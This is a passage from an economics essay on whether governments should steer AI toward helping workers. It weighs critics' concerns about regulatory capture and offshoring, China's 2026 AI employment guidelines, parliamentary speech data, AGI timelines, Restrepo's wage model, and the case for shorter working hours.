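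But the number of tellers in the United States fell by more than a third after 2010, as customers began to bank online. The example shows that a forecast of job losses can be badly wrong, and that a technology's early effect on jobs may not last. AEI expects AI to make workers more productive and eventually raise their wages. The tellers' employers certainly became more productive, but whether the tellers who left also benefited depends on what they did next.

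AEI also cites GPS, which helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. The US military developed GPS, so the government did direct the technology, although not with drivers in mind. EIG accepts that public money was important for GPS, the early internet and mRNA vaccines. But it sees a crucial difference between funding research and steering technology toward workers, because the officials who award research grants don't ask how an invention will affect the demand for labor. The government could ask them to consider this. They would probably judge it badly at first, but each mistake would waste only one grant, which is less harmful than a bad rule that can hold back a whole industry.

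### Who would end up writing the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when the companies an agency is supposed to regulate end up shaping its decisions. EIG thinks AI regulation is especially prone to this because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they understand the technology far better than officials do. The goal would also be hard to define. Officials can enforce a limit on lead in drinking water by measuring the lead, but to promote "pro-worker" AI they would have to rely on somebody's judgment, which the companies would readily offer.

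Capture can happen without corruption. Suppose a government subsidizes only tools certified for their effect on workers, and preparing the evidence costs $500,000 per product. A company with $1 billion in sales of its product would spend 0.05 percent of that revenue on certification, while a start-up with $2 million in sales would spend 25 percent. The large company might well support the rule and say sincerely that it protects workers.

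New Jersey shows how long such a rule can last. In the late 1940s, a gas station in Hackensack let drivers fill their own tanks for a few cents less per gallon. Competing station owners complained, and in 1949 the state banned self-service, officially because of the fire risk. The ban was still in force more than 75 years later. It has preserved work for attendants, so it might count as a success for labor demand, but its original supporters wanted to get rid of a cheaper competitor.

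Established workers can also capture a policy, which is a danger of defining its goal as protecting the value of skills. Doctors could argue, correctly, that diagnostic software for nurses lowers the value of medical expertise and so does not meet the definition of pro-worker AI. Doctors also have a better-organized lobby than the nurses and patients who would benefit from the software.

Proponents can fairly reply that lobbying already shapes policy. Decades of it produced the full expensing of equipment and software, and AI companies will try to influence government whether or not it tries to help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues include stricter antitrust enforcement among their policies partly because a few companies have so much power. But although capture is already a problem, a large new program would give lobbyists more to lobby for.

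Some kinds of steering are much more exposed to these risks than others:

| Policy | What officials need to know | Who could bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on work | How to replace the revenue | Employers who want special rates |
| Buying AI for public hospitals | Whether a tool helps their own staff | Large suppliers |
| Subsidies for "pro-worker" tools | Effects on jobs throughout the economy | AI companies and professional groups |
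| Bans on some kinds of automation | The same, plus what later inventions need | Established companies and their workers |

The arguments about knowledge and capture therefore count heavily against bans and certificates, but much less against a payroll tax cut, which treats a hospital and a bank alike.

### What the critics would do instead

These critics all want governments to do something. ITIF favors better training and help for people changing jobs. AEI also lists education and training, along with competitive markets and stronger safety nets. EIG would help workers who lose their jobs and make it easier to move between industries. It prefers policies that would be worth having even if AI disrupts the labor market very little.

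EIG's last point is a good test for any policy made under this much uncertainty. A few steering proposals, including cheaper hiring and better tools for teachers, pass it because they would be useful with or without an AI shock, but the certificate scheme does not.

The critics should also apply their doubts about government to their own proposals. For decades, the US program Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training and income support for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A government-funded evaluation published in 2012 found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs. Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, which is closer to a fair experiment. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.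 The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let its authority lapse.

Training can work, then, but it doesn't reliably undo the damage, and it needs political support that may not last. Someone also has to predict which jobs to train people for. An official who can't tell whether software will replace bookkeepers will have trouble advising a student on whether to become one. Cash support avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which job a person lost or will find.

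### Would automation move abroad?

ITIF warns that a country that suppresses labor-saving technology will lose investment, production and jobs to countries that don't. Suppose a call-center company employs 100 people and could serve the same customers with 60 if it used AI. If the government prevents that, the policy saves jobs only while the company keeps more than 60 percent of its customers. A company that sells to price-conscious clients abroad could easily lose more than 40 percent. A hospital is unlikely to lose many patients this way, since few people will go abroad for routine care.

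Some of the best evidence for ITIF's warning comes from Acemoglu himself. With Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, he studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015, of which 598 adopted robots. The adopters hired more people, because lower costs helped them win orders, but their competitors lost so much business that employment across the industry fell. If the robots are in one country and most of the competitors are in another, the first country may gain jobs while the second loses them. A government that holds robots back on its own might therefore not help its factory workers, even if all countries together would have more factory jobs with fewer robots.

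This is a problem for policies that raise employers' costs, but not for a lower payroll tax, which makes exporters more competitive, or a tool that helps electricians do better work. Health care and education, the two sectors Acemoglu and colleagues most want to target, face little foreign competition. A government also has more influence over which tools domestic employers use than over what developers invent, since developers sell to the whole world.

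### What China is doing about AI and jobs

Americans who argue about restraint usually have China in mind. China is trying to spread AI quickly. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) calls for faster adoption in almost every industry. The Chinese original (2025) sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By the end of 2025, over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

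China's leaders are also worried about jobs. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an employment plan for 2026 to 2030 that aims to create jobs with AI while keeping employment stable in labor-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*). In October its General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment that set out 18 tasks. Officials are to assess the risk to jobs before approving AI projects likely to have a large impact (Zhang and Fan, 2026, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*).

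Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) also reports that the government wants to prioritize AI for work that is dangerous or short of workers, and to manage its scope, pace and intensity carefully in labor-intensive industries. Under the guidelines, companies that introduce AI on a large scale should warn affected employees and help them move to other work. A notice in *National Business Daily* (2026) adds that companies should try an "unemployment buffer period" for this purpose.

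Much of this is steering in the broad sense, since it tries to change which technologies employers adopt. The caution about labor-intensive industries is closer to slowing adoption, and the buffer period is meant to soften its effects. The guidelines mostly don't try to get developers to invent a different kind of tool. They do aim to create more jobs in the AI industry itself. *Beijing Daily*'s *Guarding Against a Huge Short-Term Shock to the Labor Market* (2026) mentions plans for central and western China to take on data labeling, or tagging examples for AI systems to learn from. That creates new tasks, but they often don't require scarce expertise.

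Some Chinese economists make arguments very similar to those of the American proponents. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute quoted by Yicai Global, suggests regulating unnecessary displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society, which is almost a definition of so-so automation. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants to steer AI's development and build up low-productivity services where lower prices would attract many more customers.

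By April 2026, Chinese courts had gone further than the guidelines by ruling that companies can't fire workers simply to replace them with AI. Still, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes workers as vulnerable, because the economy is sluggish and the push to adopt AI comes from the country's top leaders. *Responding to AI's Impact on Jobs One Step Early* (2026), a *Beijing Daily* commentary on the guidelines, insists that reducing displacement doesn't mean slowing AI down.

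The guidelines are too new to have shown any effect, and they urge companies to give notice but do not require it. But they make it hard to argue that China will automate everything as fast as it can while other countries hesitate. If the US government encouraged AI in understaffed nursing homes and was more careful with call centers, it would be doing roughly what China says it is doing. Still, other competitors may be less cautious, and China could drop the policy if growth slows further.

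### What politicians propose in 33 parliaments

Critics fear that politicians will interfere too much with AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) looked at what politicians actually propose, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not China.

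They first searched for terms related to AI and automation in each language, which produced 19,411 speeches. A language model then processed these in the original language, without being given the speaker's party, and picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. For each one, it recorded whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and up to two responses the speaker wanted. The model's choice of relevant speeches matched a human coder's on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, the model agreed with a second coder 85.8 percent of the time.

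| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for companies adopting AI, infrastructure |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker voice, limits on surveillance, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Politicians therefore propose to regulate or restrict AI about as often as they propose to train workers, and almost ten times as often as they propose to compensate them. But the second row overstates their interest in steering AI toward workers. When the researchers grouped the speeches by topic, 36 percent of the regulation category concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, 27 percent concerned safeguards against displacement, and 13 percent concerned rules on platform work and management by algorithm. If those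 proportions are right, only about 9 percent of all responses dealt directly with protecting jobs or working conditions from AI. The first row may also include some steering, because a grant for tools that help nurses would count as enablement, just like a grant for software that replaces them.

Parties differ more over what AI means for workers than over how often they mention it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view called AI a threat. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties saw an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. The radical right's optimism is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance preferred to promote AI. Parties in government were keener on AI than parties in opposition.

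Speeches are not laws, and even in 2026 fewer than one in a hundred dealt with AI and work. Still, heavy-handed protection of workers doesn't look like governments' most likely mistake with AI. More than half of the proposals would use public money or policy to speed up adoption, and the largest group of arguments for AI's benefits was about competitiveness and innovation. Officials who help companies adopt AI also have to guess which uses will succeed, and the largest AI companies have a strong incentive to lobby for that help.

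## Does steering make sense if AI can soon do most work?

Most arguments about steering assume that employers will still need people for decades. An AI assistant that makes nurses more valuable is a poor investment if machines replace nurses soon after it arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues are skeptical that AGI is "anywhere close to imminent." They also expect assistants to keep an advantage over machines that work alone, because those machines must be nearly flawless. But progress in 2026 has made it harder to assume that AGI is distant, and machines that work alone need to be nearly flawless only in some jobs.

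### How reliable does a machine have to be?

People make mistakes as well as machines, so an employer cares about how much the machine's mistakes cost. Some would be too costly for anyone to accept, such as a spreadsheet inventing numbers or a robot failing during heart surgery.

Suppose AI processes an insurance claim for $2. A person can check the result for another $15, catching nine in ten mistakes. Checking is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $15 of damage per claim. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers.

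| AI's error rate | The insurer drops the checker if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $167 |
| 2 percent | $833 |
| 0.5 percent | $3,333 |

A mediocre system can therefore replace people where mistakes do little harm, while even a very good one needs supervision in an operating room. Checking the system's work also takes less labor than doing the original job. If an employee used to spend $50 worth of time on each claim, the insurer now needs 70 percent less labor per claim. Some high-stakes work is already going to machines. Acemoglu and his coauthors themselves note that driverless taxis are spreading across US cities.

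AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are much less dependable across a whole job. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models often settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

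They are improving quickly, though. The best models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's scoring guide in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Epoch is one small organization with unusual work, but AI systems also appear useful, if far from flawless, on other tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 38.8 percent on ten tasks from companies' private code.

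### How soon could AI do most work?

The most dramatic recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

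The group's forecasts have changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup from AI by November. The group has also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

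The blogger thezvi writes in *You Better Mechanize* that even the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, thought AGI was relatively far off when they started it.

The timing also depends on the kind of work. Software that can do all office work still can't rewire a building or lift a patient without a capable robot. Many of the tools that advocates of steering want are for electricians, nurses and custodians, whose work might take longer to automate than programmers' work. But very capable AI could speed up the development of robots, so nobody knows how much longer.

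### Is full automation inevitable?

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), think full automation will come eventually. *The future of AI is already written* argues that people cannot choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. In their view, each invention depends on earlier ones and appears soon after it becomes possible. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to make aluminum in 1886, and rival inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, cities built on grids, and tax officials.

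They conclude that governments can delay a technology that offers a large advantage but cannot prevent it. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the software spread over the internet. Full automation would offer a similarly large advantage, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only one.

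The examples are good evidence that knowledge spreads, but weaker evidence that every society uses it in the same way. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, but the Aztecs had no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and his coauthors consider a better test, spread despite treaties. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today.

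Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint of nuclear power by saying that a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works almost as well for almost the same cost. This concession also applies to so-so automation, because the worker it replaces is such a substitute. By their own reasoning, a government should be able to discourage a $25 machine that replaces a $30 worker, even if it can't hold back one that costs $3.

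The essay also treats a delay as a failure. Even if full automation is inevitable, a 20-year delay would give a 45-year-old worker time to reach retirement age. It would also postpone any benefits, and the Mechanize founders would rather hurry because they expect full automation to bring medical cures that extend billions of lives. A government could let AI move quickly in medical research and more slowly in call centers, as long as it can restrain AI in call centers without holding up the research.

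Their claim about cost is not certain either. A company may be able to build a thousand cleaning robots, but the robots could still cost more than cleaners. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already automate. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In November 2026 the consultancy SemiAnalysis still thought that many tasks weren't worth the price of a top model (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

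But the cost of AI may not protect workers for long. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

### What happens to wages when machines can do everything?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why wages might not fall to zero. In his model, AI can do any job with enough computing power, or compute, which includes the energy and machines needed for physical work. Compute keeps growing but is never free, because it always has another use.

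Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, which might include live performance or hospitality, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

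For people who compete with machines, the wage is

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose replacing a nurse for a year takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could produce $700 of other goods. The nurse then earns $70,000. A hospital wouldn't pay more, because AI would be cheaper, and competition from other hospitals would keep the pay from falling lower. People who still do supplementary work earn less than AI would cost, because otherwise employers would automate that work too.

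Better software doesn't necessarily lower this wage. If AI became ten times more efficient at everything, replacing the nurse would take 10 units instead of 100, but each unit would produce $7,000 of goods instead of $700. The nurse's wage would fall if AI improved faster at nursing than at other work.

Wages stop growing, however, while the economy continues to expand with compute. Labor's share of income can't exceed human work's share of total computing capacity, if one measures human work by the compute needed to replace it:

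| Compute compared with all human work | Maximum labor share |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50 percent |
| 9 times as much | 10 percent |
| 99 times as much | 1 percent |

Labor's share of income eventually approaches zero, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the compute. This need not happen soon. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those estimates, all the computers together equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

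Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could in principle form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much on average. This is reassuring only under strict conditions. If data centers bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone could no longer afford to live as before. And because the comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all, Thompson and colleagues doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would necessarily help workers. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay people less than the market wage the model predicts.

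A paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If machines can do everything people can, wages collapse. This can be consistent with Restrepo's result, because a worker's skill may be especially valuable just before AI masters it. Wages can then fall sharply from that peak and still be higher than they were before computers.

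How suddenly wages fall depends on whether compute or AI capability is scarce. If AI can do a job but compute is expensive, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and a breakthrough makes a job automatable, wages can drop at once. Steering could do some good during a gradual transition. Once machines can do all the essential work, the choice of technology has little effect on wages, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's model redistribution replaces steering.

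### Why steer anyway?

One defense of steering is that nobody knows which forecast is right. Suppose a $600 million program needs three years to develop a tool, which then raises nurses' pay by a total of $300 million a year until machines can do the job. If machines can do it in two years, the program achieves nothing. If they take 14 years, nurses gain $3.3 billion. Leaving aside interest, the program is worthwhile if the later date has at least about an 18 percent chance. Someone who thinks early automation is likely could therefore still support the program.

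But the same calculation favors policies that would help in both futures, such as a good system of cash support. It also favors steering that works quickly. A payroll tax cut can affect hiring within months, while a research program may produce its first tool after the date when forecasters expect AI to be able to do all office work.

Korinek defends steering on the grounds that it allows time to set up other ways of sharing income, which can take years even when the money is available. Alaska's voters approved a fund for the state's oil revenue in 1976, and residents received their first dividend in 1982. Congress created Social Security in 1935, and regular monthly payments began in 1940. Workers may also have a better chance of winning such programs while employers still need their labor, which is the concern behind Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap.

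If AI can replace most office workers by 2028, though, grants for better tools will come too late to delay job losses. Only measures that quickly change what employers adopt could do that, such as taxing automation that saves employers little money, and these work partly by slowing adoption. A delay is also useful only if governments use it to prepare. Voters might be less interested in a new income system after several more years of stable wages than after a sudden rise in unemployment.

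Korinek and Stiglitz offer a third defense of steering, for a future in which labor has lost much of its value. They suggest that innovation should then focus on human well-being instead of labor productivity. A government might fund technology that lets frail people live at home, or that removes the unpleasant parts of jobs people enjoy. The government would no longer need to predict wages, but it would have to judge what makes lives better. Such benefits are at least as hard to measure as effects on wages, and at least as easy for companies to claim.

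### Should people work less instead?

David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, thinks advocates of steering put too much value on work. In *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (2024), he criticizes *Power and Progress* for seeking more good jobs while overlooking the chance to use AI to shorten the working week and improve the work that remains. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams go further in *Inventing the Future* (2015), calling for full automation along with shorter hours and a basic income. In their view, technology should eliminate dull jobs, as long as the workers share in the gain.

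Suppose a company has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the hours of work the company needs by 20 percent. It could lay off 20 people, or keep all 100 and give them a 32-hour week at the same weekly pay. With the shorter week, its payroll doesn't fall, so the employees receive the whole benefit and the company has no reason to pay for the AI. A 36-hour week at the same weekly pay would divide the gain between the company and its workers, because the company would need 89 people and its payroll would fall by 11 percent.

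This is one reason productivity doesn't automatically bring leisure. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected a 15-hour week within a century. The US manufacturing week fell from about 60 hours in the late 19th century to about 40 by 1940, with the help of unions and a federal overtime law. It has changed little since, although workers now produce several times as much per hour.

Shorter hours may not save jobs, either. German unions negotiated shorter weeks in the 1980s and 1990s, and the economist Jennifer Hunt found that hourly pay rose enough to protect monthly earnings but employment didn't increase. That result is disappointing for anyone who wants to spread work among more people, but better for Spencer, since the workers gained free time without losing income.

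### What jobs provide besides pay

A job also gives people a routine, companionship and a feeling of being useful. Restrepo argues that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI nobody would miss their work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking job loss to early death, family breakdown and drug abuse. But people who lose a job usually lose income too, and often live among others who still work, so we can't tell from these studies how people would fare if everyone had money and few had jobs.

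In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues gave some paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The paid work improved mental well-being much more than the money alone, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The refugees had few other ways to spend their time, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

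People may not need much work to get these benefits. Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in the United Kingdom and found that moving from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of mental health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. Healthier people may find jobs more easily, which could explain part of the association, but the study offers little evidence that well-being depends on a 40-hour week.

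Some of the harm of unemployment may also come from the social expectation that people should have a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. Retirement freed them from that expectation. If most people no longer worked, being without a job might carry less shame, though it could still be lonely or dull.

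Trials of a four-day week support Spencer more directly. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees in six countries, at 141 organizations that cut hours without cutting pay. After six months, employees reported less burnout and better mental and physical health than those at 12 companies that hadn't made the change. The organizations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could most easily shorten the week.

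Together, these studies support shorter hours more than they support full-time work or no work. They are also a reason to steer AI toward removing tiring and lonely tasks, even when that doesn't make anyone's expertise more valuable. But shorter hours at the same hourly wage mean a pay cut, and a cashier who can barely pay the rent may need more hours. If automation lowers hourly pay, people in the worst jobs will be the least able to work less unless they have another source of income.
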